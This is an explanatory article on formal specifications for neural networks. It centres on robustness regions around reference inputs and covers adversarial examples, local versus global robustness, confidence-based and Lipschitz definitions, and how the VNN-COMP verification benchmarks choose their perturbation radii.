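# Robustness regions around inputs as formal specifications for neural networks

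## What is a formal specification for a neural network, and why is one hard to write?

A formal specification for a neural network is a mathematical statement of required behaviour. It gives a condition on the network's inputs and a condition that the resulting outputs must meet, which a computer program can then try to prove or refute. Since about 2017, the specification researchers have used most is the robustness region, a set of inputs close to one known example, within which the network's answer must not change. This is a modest requirement, because a network that recognises traffic signs could meet it around a thousand photographs and still get the next photograph wrong.

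### Classifiers and the distance between inputs

Most of the networks in question are classifiers. A classifier is a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n\to\mathbb{R}^m$ that maps a vector of $n$ numbers to $m$ scores, one per class, and it predicts the class with the highest score. In MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, an image is a vector of 784 numbers (28 by 28 pixels), each between 0 for black and 1 for white, and a classifier computes ten scores from it. The network computes in layers. Each layer takes weighted sums of its inputs, adds constants, and applies a simple nonlinear function to each result $z$. In the verification literature this function is usually the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs $\max(0,z)$. The unit is on when $z$ is positive and off otherwise. The weights are learned from labelled examples.

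A toy network with two inputs is enough to follow the later definitions. Let its two ReLU units compute

$$h_1=\max(0,\;x_1-x_2),\qquad h_2=\max(0,\;x_1+x_2-1),$$

and let $h_1$ be the score of class A and $h_2$ the score of class B. On the input (0.8, 0.3) the scores are 0.5 and 0.1, so the network predicts A.

A specification about inputs "close to" an example needs a measure of distance. The L0 distance between two vectors is the number of coordinates in which they differ. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, and the L-infinity distance is the largest difference in any single coordinate. For example, the coordinates of (0.2, 0.5, 0.9) and (0.2, 0.8, 0.5) differ by 0, 0.3 and 0.4, so the L0 distance is 2, the L2 distance is $\sqrt{0.09+0.16}=0.5$, and the L-infinity distance is 0.4.

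These distances can rank two changes in opposite orders. Shifting every pixel of an MNIST image by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8 and an L-infinity distance of 0.1, while turning one black pixel white gives a distance of 1 under both. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, gives the example of a handwritten 7 with a small bright dot added. An L-infinity region around the 7 must have a radius of 1 to include the version with the dot, and it then also includes the all-black and all-white images, neither of which is a 7.

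### Proof and testing

Formal verification is older than neural networks and began with ordinary programs and circuits. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2020) describes the general procedure. An engineer gives a tool a model of the system, a model of its environment and a property, and the tool determines whether the system satisfies the property in that environment. If it doesn't, the tool normally returns a counterexample, which is a run of the system that violates the property.

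For a network that maps an input to an output in a single pass, the procedure reduces to one sentence of logic:

$$\text{for every } x,\ \text{if } P(x) \text{ then } Q(x, f(x)).$$

$P$ is the precondition, which specifies the inputs covered and so serves as the environment model. $Q$ is the postcondition, which the output must satisfy for every one of those inputs. Seshia, Desai and colleagues (2018) adopted this form from program verification in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, and *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) still defines a specification as such a pair. A verifier is a program that tries either to prove that $Q$ holds for every input satisfying $P$ or to find a counterexample, which is an input that satisfies $P$ but whose output violates $Q$.

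Much-studied specifications of this form concern a network that steers an aircraft away from intruders. The network scores each possible manoeuvre and chooses the one with the lowest score. In one specification that Albarghouthi reproduces, the precondition is that the intruder is at least 55,947 feet away and slow while the own aircraft is fast, with a numerical threshold for each speed. The postcondition is that the score for doing nothing stays below 1,500. This covers only part of what one would want, since doing nothing can score below 1,500 without having the lowest score. Albarghouthi adds that finding such conditions takes somebody who knows collision avoidance, and that even this person may overlook cases.

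Testing takes much less computation than verification, but *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) points out that a test checks only one input vector. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry calculate that there are $256^{1{,}800{,}000}$ possible colour camera images of 1,000 by 600 pixels, a number with more than four million digits.

Even widely used ordinary software can fail on rare inputs in such a space. TimSort is the default sorting method for collections of objects in the Java standard library. When de Gouw, de Boer and colleagues (2017), in *Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections*, tried to prove it correct, they found that it could crash. The maintainers had responded to an earlier bug report by enlarging an internal array from 19 places to 24, but the code still relied on a condition that it did not always restore.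 On a specially constructed input of 67,108,864 elements, the program ran out of room in the array and stopped with an error. The attempted proof led to this input, which a tester would have had to guess.

### Sorting and stop signs

Such proofs are possible because everyone agrees on what a sorting program should do, and the requirement fits on one line: the output contains exactly the elements of the input, and no element is larger than the next. Beckert, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, proved that a fast sorting program of about 900 lines does this. Their top-level specification is eight lines long, and two of those lines contain the main requirements. Deciding what to prove took hardly any work, but the proof needed some 2,500 further lines of annotation and about four person-months. Work on the proof also revealed that the original program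 never finished when an array held the same value many times.

For perception tasks, by contrast, the postcondition is easy to write and the precondition is hard. Xie, Kersting and Neider (2022), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, consider a network that drives a car and must decelerate as soon as a stop sign appears in the front view. The postcondition is just that the output is "decelerate". The precondition has to pick out exactly the arrays of pixel values that show a stop sign, covering every position, shape, angle and colour in which one can appear to a camera. Nobody can write such a precondition. Xie and colleagues argue that if somebody could, machine learning would be unnecessary, because a programmer could build the detector from the definition.

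Geng, Le and colleagues (2022) also say, in *Towards Reliable Neural Specifications*, that writing a proper specification on raw inputs is no easier than programming a solution to the learning problem. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) likewise states that anyone with a precise definition of correctness would probably no longer need the network.

Specifying a task can be much easier than performing it. The one-line definition of a sorted list is not a sorting algorithm, and checking that a list is in order is far easier than sorting it. In classification, however, a definition of the pixel arrays that show a stop sign is already a stop-sign detector if a computer can evaluate it, though perhaps a slow one. The difficulty of writing a specification therefore comes from the task and has little to do with neural networks as such. Seshia, Desai and colleagues point out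 that a network trained to sort arrays can have the same complete specification as any other sorting program.

The argument also applies only to complete specifications. Someone who cannot define a cat can still state some things that a cat recogniser should do, and Albarghouthi recommends this approach.

For perception tasks, people do have labelled data. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry observe that labelled examples are often the only specification of correct behaviour that a learned component gets. A data set can be read as a precondition and a postcondition, but the precondition covers only a finite list of points, so checking the specification amounts to running a test suite. It doesn't define the correct output for an image that differs from a labelled one in the last digit of one pixel.

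### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that a network can classify a photograph correctly and misclassify a copy that no person could tell apart from it. Until then, it had seemed safe to assume that both would get the same label. They took an image $x$ that a network classified correctly, chose a wrong label, and looked for the smallest change $r$, in L2 distance, for which the network gave $x+r$ the wrong label while all pixel values stayed in the permitted range. Finding the smallest $r$ exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimisation method to minimise a weighted sum of the size of $r$ and the network's loss on the wrong label. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied, and called the altered images adversarial examples.

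The changes were tiny. On AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, the root-mean-square change per pixel averaged 0.0065 over 64 images. A fair share of the altered images also misled networks that the team had trained on entirely different data, so the effect was not specific to one training run.

The comparison with random noise matters most for verification. One small MNIST network misclassified every training image after an optimiser altered the images by 0.058 on average, but random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors on the same network. Even with noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, the network classified about half of them correctly. Misclassified images therefore lie very close to correctly classified ones, but in regions so small that random sampling around an image will almost never find one. Someone who tested the network on thousands of noisy copies of an image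 would have found no errors and wrongly concluded that it was robust.

Komendantskaya (2025) calls the problem still unresolved in *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, and *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) finds that small changes to an input can make most convolutional networks misclassify it.

### Requiring the same label nearby

Adversarial examples suggested a specification that somebody could actually write. Take an input $x_0$ whose label $c$ is known, and require the network to give label $c$ to everything near $x_0$. With L-infinity as the distance and a radius $\varepsilon$, the requirement is

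$$\text{for every } x \text{ with } \|x-x_0\|_\infty\le\varepsilon \text{ and every class } j\ne c:\quad f_c(x)-f_j(x)>0.$$

The precondition is the robustness region, and $x_0$ is its reference input. This region is an L-infinity ball, the set of inputs in which no coordinate differs from $x_0$ by more than $\varepsilon$. It is also a box, which means each coordinate has a lower and an upper limit, and here all its sides are equal. The difference $f_c(x)-f_j(x)$ is the margin of the required class over the rival $j$. The region is safe if the margin over every rival is positive at every input in the region.

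This specification does not define a stop sign. A person has labelled one photograph as a stop sign, and the specification extends that label to every image within the chosen distance, on the assumption that a small enough change does not turn a stop sign into something else. As Komendantskaya stresses, the requirement covers inputs that belong to no data set, so a network cannot learn it from examples alone. The label $c$ must also be the true one, because if the specification required only that the prediction stay the same, a network that is wrong at $x_0$ could satisfy it by giving the same wrong answer for every nearby input.

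Suppose the toy network's reference input is (0.8, 0.3), with label A, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.1. The region is the square with $x_1$ between 0.7 and 0.9 and $x_2$ between 0.2 and 0.4. The first unit is on everywhere in this square, so the score of A is $x_1-x_2$. Where the second unit is also on, the margin is $(x_1-x_2)-(x_1+x_2-1)=1-2x_2$, which is at least 0.2. Where the second unit is off, the margin is $x_1-x_2$, which is at least 0.3. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs in the region, so the region is safe. With $\varepsilon=0.25$ the specification is false, because the region now contains the counterexample (0.8, 0.55), which scores 0.25 for A and 0.35 for B.

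Splitting into cases is easy with two units but impractical with thousands, so many verifiers approximate and sometimes have to answer "unknown". In *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019) call a verifier sound if the specification holds whenever the verifier reports that it does. They call it complete if it never answers "unknown" and reports a violation only where there is one. A complete verifier therefore always decides, given enough time. Usage of both terms varies, as *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) mentions. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound.

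The toy network shows how a sound verifier can be incomplete. Suppose that, to save work, the verifier bounds the two scores separately over the square with $\varepsilon=0.1$. The score of A is at least 0.3, reached at (0.7, 0.4), and the score of B is at most 0.3, reached at (0.9, 0.4). These bounds show only that the margin is at least 0, but the specification requires it to be more than 0. The verifier therefore has to return "unknown", even though the true margin is at least 0.2 throughout the square.

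## What did Seshia et al. (2018) say about robustness, and how have the definitions been refined since?

In 2018, Seshia and colleagues surveyed possible specifications for neural networks, including the requirement that a network give the same answer for inputs close to a known example. They found that researchers had written surprisingly little about what to verify, even as interest in verification grew. They therefore collected the properties that papers on designing, attacking and verifying networks had relied on, often without stating them formally. They did not propose robustness regions as the standard specification. They wrote that definitions of robustness are "not enough by themselves", because someone still has to relate them to what the application needs.

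### Robustness among other specifications

Some specifications in the survey describe the whole system that contains the network. For example, a car with automatic braking must stay more than a fixed distance from every obstacle while it is moving. An engineer can state this requirement precisely without defining what an obstacle looks like to a camera.

Other specifications concern the network alone, and the most general form is a precondition paired with a postcondition. Semantic invariance requires the same answer for all inputs that are equivalent for the task, so a car detector should still report a car after the car moves within the picture. Monotonicity requires outputs to follow an ordering of the inputs. If two loan applicants differ only in income, the network should not reject the one who earns more and accept the other. Fairness can mean similar decisions for similar people, equal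 approval rates across groups, or the same decision if a protected attribute of the applicant had been different. The survey also covers assumptions about the distribution of inputs, coverage targets for test suites, requirements over time for networks with memory, and the correctness of the learning algorithm.

These categories overlap. For example, robustness and fairness between similar people both require similar outputs for similar inputs, but with different definitions of similarity. In a later talk, *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, Seshia (2021) classified the same properties by whether they concern the system or a component, whether they apply to single runs or sets of runs, whether they are yes-or-no conditions or quantities, and what purpose they serve. In this scheme, a robustness region is a yes-or-no condition on single runs of one component.

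### Robustness around one input

The survey first defines local robustness from an attacker's point of view, as an optimisation problem for a fixed input $x$:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \mu(\delta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \delta\in\Delta,\quad f_w(x+\delta)\in T(x).$$

Here $\delta$ is the change added to the input $x$, and $\mu(\delta)$ is its size, usually an L2 or L-infinity distance. $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker can make, and $f_w$ is the network with weights $w$. $T(x)$ is the set of outputs the attacker wants, for example every label except the correct one. The minimum is the size of the smallest change in $\Delta$ that produces one of those outputs.

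The yes-or-no version fixes a bound $\beta$ and requires that no smaller change does harm:

$$\text{for every } \delta:\ \text{if } \mu(\delta)<\beta \text{ and } \delta\in\Delta,\ \text{then } f_w(x+\delta)\notin T(x).$$

When the distance is L-infinity, every change is allowed, and $T(x)$ contains all the wrong labels, this is the robustness region of radius $\beta$, excluding its boundary.

The toy network scores class A as $\max(0,x_1-x_2)$ and class B as $\max(0,x_1+x_2-1)$. Around the input (0.8, 0.3), B overtakes A only once $x_2$ rises above 0.5, so the nearest harmful change is 0.2 away and the network is robust at this input for every $\beta$ up to 0.2. When $\beta$ is exactly 0.2, the strict inequality matters because the two scores are equal on part of the square's edge.

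Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *A Formalization of Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to bring the competing definitions into one scheme. They call an input $x^*$ a failure of the network at $x$ if it meets three constraints:

- Admissibility: $x^*$ belongs to a set of permitted inputs.
- Distance: a chosen measure of the difference between $x$ and $x^*$ stays within a limit $\alpha$.
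- Target behaviour: $x^*$ changes the network's behaviour in the way the attacker wants, by at least an amount $\beta$.

Known attacks differ in how they fill these three places. Szegedy and colleagues, for example, required one particular wrong label and minimized $\alpha$. An attacker who accepts any wrong label has an easier task. A robustness region has to exclude this attacker too, so its margin must be positive over every rival class. The scheme makes definitions easy to compare, but it doesn't help decide which distance or which set of permitted inputs suits a given application.

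### All inputs, average losses and scenes

A guarantee around one input is silent about every input outside the region. The obvious extension, which Seshia and colleagues call global robustness, repeats the local condition for every $x$:

$$\text{for every } x \text{ and every } \delta:\ \text{if } \mu(\delta)<\beta \text{ and } \delta\in\Delta,\ \text{then } f_w(x+\delta)\notin T(x).$$

If $T(x)$ means "every label except the correct one", this formula presupposes a correct label for every possible array of pixels, and nobody can supply that. The survey's alternative form needs no correct labels, because it compares the network's answers with each other:

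$$\text{for all } x_1,x_2:\ \text{if } \mu(x_1-x_2)<\beta \text{ and } x_1-x_2\in\Delta,\ \text{then } f_w(x_1)\approx f_w(x_2).$$

The symbol $\approx$ means that two answers are similar, in a sense the user has to choose. It could require equal labels or nearly equal scores, and this choice determines whether any useful network can satisfy the formula.

The loss-based version comes from research on training networks to resist attacks. It is the quantity

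$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in\Delta}\ \ell\big(w,(x+\delta,\,y)\big)\Big],$$

where $D$ is the distribution that inputs $x$ and their labels $y$ come from, and the loss $\ell$ is a penalty for a bad prediction. The maximum picks the most damaging permitted change to each input, and $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over inputs. A training procedure can try to make this number small, but a small average is compatible with terrible results on a few inputs. To get a yes-or-no condition out of it, Dreossi and colleagues compare the largest loss at a single input with a threshold.

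All of these definitions measure closeness in pixels. Semantic robustness measures it in a space of scene features, such as the positions of cars and pedestrians and the shape of the road:

$$\text{for all } s,s':\ \text{if } s\approx_S s',\ \text{then } f_w(R(s))\approx f_w(R(s')).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ describe two scenes, $\approx_S$ means that the scenes are similar, and $R$ is a rendering function that turns a description into pixels. Similar scenes can produce images whose pixels differ greatly. For example, if a white vertical line, one pixel wide, on a black background moves one pixel to the right, the scene hardly changes, but the L-infinity distance between the images is 1, the largest possible. Conversely, an image with faint noise added may be very close to the original in pixels, yet be one that the renderer cannot produce from any scene.

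Seshia et al. (2018) note that the usual attacks can be applied to scenes if $R$ is differentiable, since an attacker can then calculate how small changes in the scene affect the loss. They described work on feature spaces and renderers as very preliminary. Some simple changes, such as brightening an image, can be made with a formula instead of a renderer.

### One run or two

The survey also sorts properties by how many runs of a network are needed to show a violation. In a feed-forward network, the input determines every value the network computes, so each input gives one run, or trace. A trace property is one that each run satisfies or violates on its own. Robustness around a fixed reference input is a trace property. The required label is known in advance, so a single run with a different label is enough to show a violation.

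The version over pairs of inputs, by contrast, is a hyperproperty, meaning that it can only be judged by looking at several runs together. For example, the toy network gives label A to (0.8, 0.499) and label B to (0.8, 0.501). Neither label is wrong by itself, but together they show that two inputs only 0.002 apart get different labels. Two runs are enough to refute this version, so it is also called a 2-safety property, as is monotonicity.

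Verifiers built for single runs can still check such properties by treating two copies of the network as one network with twice as many inputs and outputs. The precondition then requires the two halves of the input to be close, and the postcondition compares the two halves of the output. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, and Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, both use this technique, which is standard in program verification.

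Seshia and colleagues expected 2-safety properties to be, in theory, not much harder to verify than ordinary ones. *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) partly supports this. For ReLU networks and L-infinity distance, Wurm proved that checking whether the label stays the same around one input is co-NP-complete, and so is checking a limit on how much the output changes between any two close inputs. For problems in this class, every violation has a short certificate, but no known polynomial-time method settles every case.

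Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) report in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* that local verifiers scaled to thousands of neurons, while earlier global ones managed tens at most. The size of the precondition probably explains part of this gap. Many ReLU units stay on or stay off across a small region, and a verifier can treat those units exactly, but far fewer do so across a whole input space.

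### Why a useful classifier cannot be robust everywhere

If "similar answers" means equal labels, global robustness is impossible for any classifier that uses at least two labels on a connected input space. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose that for some $\varepsilon>0$ a classifier gives equal labels to any two inputs at most $\varepsilon$ apart. Let $a$ and $b$ be any two inputs in a box, such as the set of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The straight line from $a$ to $b$ lies inside the box. Choose points

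$$a=p_0,\ p_1,\ \dots,\ p_N=b$$

along it, each at most $\varepsilon$ from the next. Then $p_0$ and $p_1$ have equal labels, $p_1$ and $p_2$ have equal labels, and so on up to $b$. Hence $a$ and $b$ have the same label, and since they were arbitrary, the classifier uses only one. In a connected space of another shape, a finite chain of such steps still joins any two points, so the argument goes through.

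For MNIST with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the chain needs at most ten steps. A classifier that was robust everywhere would have to give the same label to a 3, an 8 and an all-black image. Storing images with 256 brightness levels does not avoid this problem, because the chain still exists whenever $\varepsilon$ is at least one level.

The proof doesn't depend on how the network works or how it was trained. Every network with two labels on such a space violates global robustness, so Mangal and colleagues were too cautious when they wrote that most real-world networks are likely to violate it.

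One loophole is to let tied classes count as either label. A classifier can then satisfy the robustness requirement if a strip of exact ties separates its classes and is too wide for any region to cross. Wurm constructs such a function but calls this kind of function very artificial, since the usual training methods don't produce these strips.

### Global requirements that a network can meet

One way to get around the proof is to limit how much the scores may change instead of constraining the labels. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) requires that a chosen output of the network differ by at most $\gamma$ between any two inputs in a given box that are at most $\varepsilon$ apart. This suits controllers, whose commands should not jump when the situation hardly changes. It also works at decision boundaries, because the scores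 can cross smoothly there.

If every score moves by at most $\gamma$, every margin moves by at most $2\gamma$, so the label stays the same around any input whose margins all exceed $2\gamma$. In the toy network, moving each coordinate by up to $\varepsilon$ changes each score by at most $2\varepsilon$, so a margin above $4\varepsilon$ is enough. The input (0.8, 0.3) has a margin of 0.4, which guarantees its label for every $\varepsilon$ below 0.1. The true limit is 0.2, so using one bound for all inputs loses half of the safe distance.

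Fukuda and colleagues tested their tool, SABRE, on 817 problems involving aircraft collision avoidance, digits, small photographs and traffic signs. When SABRE cannot decide a problem, it splits the problem according to whether the difference between the two copies of a neuron is positive or negative. It solved more problems than versions that split on the neurons of each copy separately, but it is still incomplete.

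Another way round is to keep the requirement of equal labels but apply it only where the network is confident. The confidence of a prediction is the largest of the values $e^{f_i(x)}/\sum_j e^{f_j(x)}$, which turn the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1. In 2024 Athavale and colleagues required that

$$\text{if } \lVert x-x'\rVert\le\varepsilon \text{ and } \mathrm{conf}(x)>\tau,\ \text{then } \mathrm{class}(x)=\mathrm{class}(x').$$

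The chain in the impossibility proof now breaks if the network's confidence drops to $\tau$ or below before the chain gets within one step of another class. In tests on a small network for credit decisions, they found counterexamples for thresholds below 0.7 and proved the property for thresholds above 0.75.

This condition is asymmetric, since only the prediction at $x$ has to be confident. Athavale and colleagues argued in 2026 that it is often stricter than necessary. Suppose a network classifies a picture as a dog with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels changes the label to cat with 60% confidence. A system that refers every prediction below 80% to a person would never act on the second one. Their symmetric version therefore requires equal labels only if both predictions have confidence above $\tau$.

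The asymmetric condition implies the symmetric one for the same $\varepsilon$ and $\tau$, but not the other way round. Their counterexample to the converse is a network with one input $x$ and two scores, $x$ and 0. Its confidence exceeds 0.75 when $x$ is above $\ln 3\approx1.099$ or below $-1.099$. Confident inputs of different classes are at least 2.197 apart, so the symmetric condition holds for $\varepsilon=1.5$. The asymmetric condition fails because 1.1 is a confident input and $-0.4$, exactly 1.5 away, has the other label.

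A network can satisfy both conditions simply by never being confident. Dividing all its scores by a large constant leaves every prediction unchanged but lowers every confidence towards an even split between the classes. The network then satisfies both conditions for any $\tau$ noticeably above an even split, even though the same perturbations still change its labels. A proof of confidence-based robustness is therefore informative only alongside a measure of how often the network is confident.

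TwoSafe, the 2026 tool, bounds the two runs together and also bounds their difference at every layer, which can give tighter results. For example, two copies given the same input produce identical outputs, but in one small network subtracting separately computed bounds allows a difference between $-1$ and 1, while tracking the difference gives exactly 0. On a network that recognises human activities from 561 sensor values and has 500 ReLU units, TwoSafe proved the asymmetric condition for $\varepsilon=0.001$ at every tested confidence threshold from 0.6 up, in under three seconds each.

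With $\varepsilon=0.01$, it proved the asymmetric condition only for a threshold of 0.99. It proved the symmetric condition for 0.99 and 0.9 but found a genuine counterexample at 0.6. These distances are small, since the inputs range from $-1$ to 1, making 0.001 one two-thousandth of the range. The "global" proofs for an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 300 units cover a box that spans only a small part of the range of three of the five inputs, and the proof at a threshold of 0.7 took almost two hours.

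Mangal and colleagues took a third route and asked only about probable inputs. Their probabilistic robustness allows the property to fail with a small probability $p$:

$$\Pr_{x,x'\sim D}\Big(\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert\le k\lVert x-x'\rVert\ \Big|\ \lVert x-x'\rVert\le\varepsilon\Big)\ \ge\ 1-p.$$

In words, if two inputs drawn from the distribution $D$ are at most $\varepsilon$ apart, then with probability at least $1-p$ their outputs must differ by at most $k$ times the distance between the inputs. Mangal and colleagues meant this definition for settings without an attacker, where a failure on an input that practically never occurs may be acceptable. Their proposed algorithm first computes a set that contains all violating pairs and then samples within that set to estimate its probability. They had not finished implementing it when they published.

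This definition does not rule out adversarial examples. Random sampling almost never finds them, so a network could have many and still meet the probabilistic condition. The distribution $D$ is also usually unknown. Mangal and colleagues suggest substituting a standard distribution, but when the inputs are photographs, it would mostly produce noise.

### Which definition implies which

In *Neural Network Robustness as a Verification Property*, Casadio, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2021) distinguished four definitions of robustness around a single reference input that different training methods aim for, often implicitly. Each requires a condition to hold for every $x$ within $\varepsilon$ of the reference input $x_0$, whose true class is $c$.

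| Name | Condition on every $x$ in the region |
|---|---|
| Classification robustness | $c$ has the highest score |
| Strong classification robustness | the probability given to $c$ is above $\eta$ |
| Standard robustness | $\lVert f(x)-f(x_0)\rVert\le\gamma$ |
| Lipschitz robustness | $\lVert f(x)-f(x_0)\rVert\le L\,\lVert x-x_0\rVert$ |

Lipschitz robustness implies standard robustness with $\gamma=L\varepsilon$, because no input in the region is further than $\varepsilon$ from $x_0$. The converse is false, because a network whose output changes by $\gamma$ within a distance of $\varepsilon/2$ from $x_0$ and then stays constant satisfies the standard condition but violates the Lipschitz condition with $L=\gamma/\varepsilon$.

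Strong classification robustness implies classification robustness if $\eta$ is at least 0.5, since no other class can then have a higher probability. With $\eta=0.4$ the implication fails, because the true class could get 0.42 and another class 0.45. The strong version exists because training needs a condition whose violation changes smoothly with the weights, and requiring the true class to have the highest score does not provide one.

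Neither of the two conditions on labels implies either of the two on distances, or vice versa. Casadio and colleagues show this with an ambiguous digit to which a network gives a 51% chance of being a 7. If a small change to the image lowers this to 49% and the answer changes to 9, the network violates classification robustness, although its output has hardly changed. If the change instead raises the probability to 91%, the label stays the same but the network violates standard robustness for any small $\gamma$. For images that the network classifies with high confidence, the two conditions mostly agree.

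They then trained small networks on pictures of clothing, training each network for a different condition. They used the verifier Marabou to measure the share of test images around which each condition held, with $\varepsilon=0.1$.

| Training aimed at | Classification | Standard | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Strong classification robustness | 2.0% | 1.0% | 0% |
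| Standard robustness | 2.0% | 65.8% | 0% |
| Lipschitz robustness | 34.0% | 100% | 0% |

Training for the stronger Lipschitz condition thus gave the best results on the weaker standard one. The definitions can also give very different results for the same network. The one in the last row satisfied standard robustness around every image tested but kept the right label around only a third of them. On traffic signs, the corresponding figures were 97% and 4.5%.

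The column of zeros partly reflects the constants Casadio and colleagues chose. They set both $\gamma$ and $L$ to 10, so with $\varepsilon=0.1$ the Lipschitz condition allowed the output to move by at most 1, while the standard condition allowed 10. The Lipschitz test was therefore at least ten times stricter throughout the region.

Casadio and colleagues advise against both classification conditions where possible, partly because the conditions can contradict themselves. If two reference inputs with different labels are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart in L-infinity distance, their regions overlap, and no network can give an input in the overlap both required labels. Anyone who uses such regions assumes that the examples lie well away from the true boundary between classes, which Casadio and colleagues accept is usually true.

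They prefer Lipschitz robustness, but acknowledge that it is hard to say what a given $L$ means for images. Classification robustness needs only one number, $\varepsilon$. For networks that output a command instead of a class, however, only the conditions on distance make sense, and *Neural Network Verification for Gliding Drone Control* (2025) checks one that is effectively standard robustness.

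### The true label or the network's own prediction

Definitions also differ in which label the network must give throughout the region. Casadio et al. define classification robustness using the true label, while Fukuda et al. and Mangal et al. define local robustness using the label the network gives to the reference input. The two labels are the same whenever the network classifies the reference input correctly.

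They differ at a misclassified input. Suppose the true label of (0.7, 0.8) is A. The toy network scores A at 0 and B at 0.5, so it predicts B. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the region is the square with $x_1$ between 0.6 and 0.8 and $x_2$ between 0.7 and 0.9. Where the unit for A is on, B leads by $2x_2-1$, which is at least 0.4. Where it is off, B leads by $x_1+x_2-1$, which is at least 0.3. The network therefore predicts B throughout the square, so its prediction is constant but wrong everywhere.

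Keeping the true label throughout the region is thus the same as keeping the prediction and classifying the reference input correctly. Casadio and colleagues prefer to separate these two requirements during training, because a penalty based on the true label applies wherever the network is wrong, even if its prediction is stable, and so mixes accuracy with robustness. Comparing the network's predictions with each other also works on unlabelled inputs. Used alone as a measure of quality, however, this comparison can rate a useless network highly, since a network that outputs B for every input keeps its prediction around every reference input, at any radius.

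## What regions do people draw, and who chooses their size?

Once robustness is defined, someone still has to decide which changes to an input the region allows and how large they can be. Much of the evidence on how people decide comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition between verifiers that began in 2020. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) defines an instance as a network, a specification and a time limit, and a benchmark as a set of related instances. Whoever proposes a benchmark also chooses the regions in its specifications.

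### One, two or eight brightness levels

Researchers mostly draw L-infinity balls of radius 1/255, 2/255 or 8/255 around photographs. An ordinary image file stores each brightness value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so one level is 1/255 when the values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. At 8/255, a stored value of 100 may become anything from 92 to 108, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range.

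All the values may change at once and independently. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values. Even at a radius of 2/255, each value can usually take five stored levels, which gives $5^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,100 digits. The ball also contains the fractional values between levels, which an image file cannot store.

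These radii became conventional largely because researchers train a network to withstand changes up to some radius and then verify it at the same radius. For example, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (2022) lists two networks, cifar_10_2_255 and cifar_10_8_255, that were trained for radii of 2/255 and 8/255 and have specifications with those same radii. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer benchmark built the same way, with 2/255 and 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 1/255 for TinyImageNet, a set of larger photographs in 200 classes.

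Training for a larger radius reduces accuracy. Of two networks in the newer benchmark with the same architecture, the one trained for 2/255 classifies 83.5% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, and the one trained for 8/255 only 57.2%.

In 2022 the developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN proposed a benchmark of networks with up to 286,820 neurons and used a radius of 1/255 for all of them "to ensure the appropriate level of difficulty". The developers of the verifier VeriNet used 0.03 and 0.05 for MNIST digits, or about 8 and 13 levels. A traffic-sign benchmark has radii of 1, 3, 5, 10 and 15, apparently counted in levels, around three random photographs per network. None of the proposers justifies the radius by what people can see or by how much noise a camera adds.

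### Regions sized to be difficult

A benchmark can't separate good verifiers from poor ones if they all solve the same instances. Benchmark proposers therefore adjust radii, networks and images until the instances are hard but solvable.

The α,β-CROWN team began with the training. Networks trained purely to be easy to verify were too easy for a competition, and nobody could verify networks trained purely on adversarial examples, so the team mixed the two methods. It then drew random test images and discarded three groups:

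- images that the network misclassified;
- images for which an attack found a counterexample within the radius;
- images whose region a simple form of bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits on each neuron layer by layer, could already prove safe.

The attack was projected gradient descent, which changes the input in small steps that make the correct answer less likely and pulls it back whenever it leaves the region. One of the networks sorts photographs into 100 classes. It classified 54.6% of its test images correctly. The attack failed on 40.4% of the test images, and the simple method proved 29.1% robust. Only images that the attack failed on and the simple method could not prove robust, about 11% of the test set, could enter the benchmark.

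The 2026 competition still uses part of this benchmark. About 18% of its instances for the 100-class photographs now have known counterexamples. The team kept these instances to catch verifiers that claim to prove false specifications.

Some proposers fit the radius to each image. The OVAL team argued in 2022 that a single radius for all images makes some instances trivial for every verifier and others impossible. It ran two searches for each image, one for the largest radius at which an attack still fails and one for the smallest radius at which a simple bounding method fails to prove safety. Calling the smaller result $\varepsilon_{lb}$ and the larger $\varepsilon_{ub}$, it set

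$$\varepsilon=\tfrac13\,\varepsilon_{lb}+\tfrac23\,\varepsilon_{ub}.$$

For example, if the simple method starts to fail at 2/255 and the attack fails up to 5/255, the radius is 4/255. The paper on the verifier MN-BaB uses a simpler rule. It sets the radius to 70% of the smallest one at which an attack succeeds, searching no further than 0.005.

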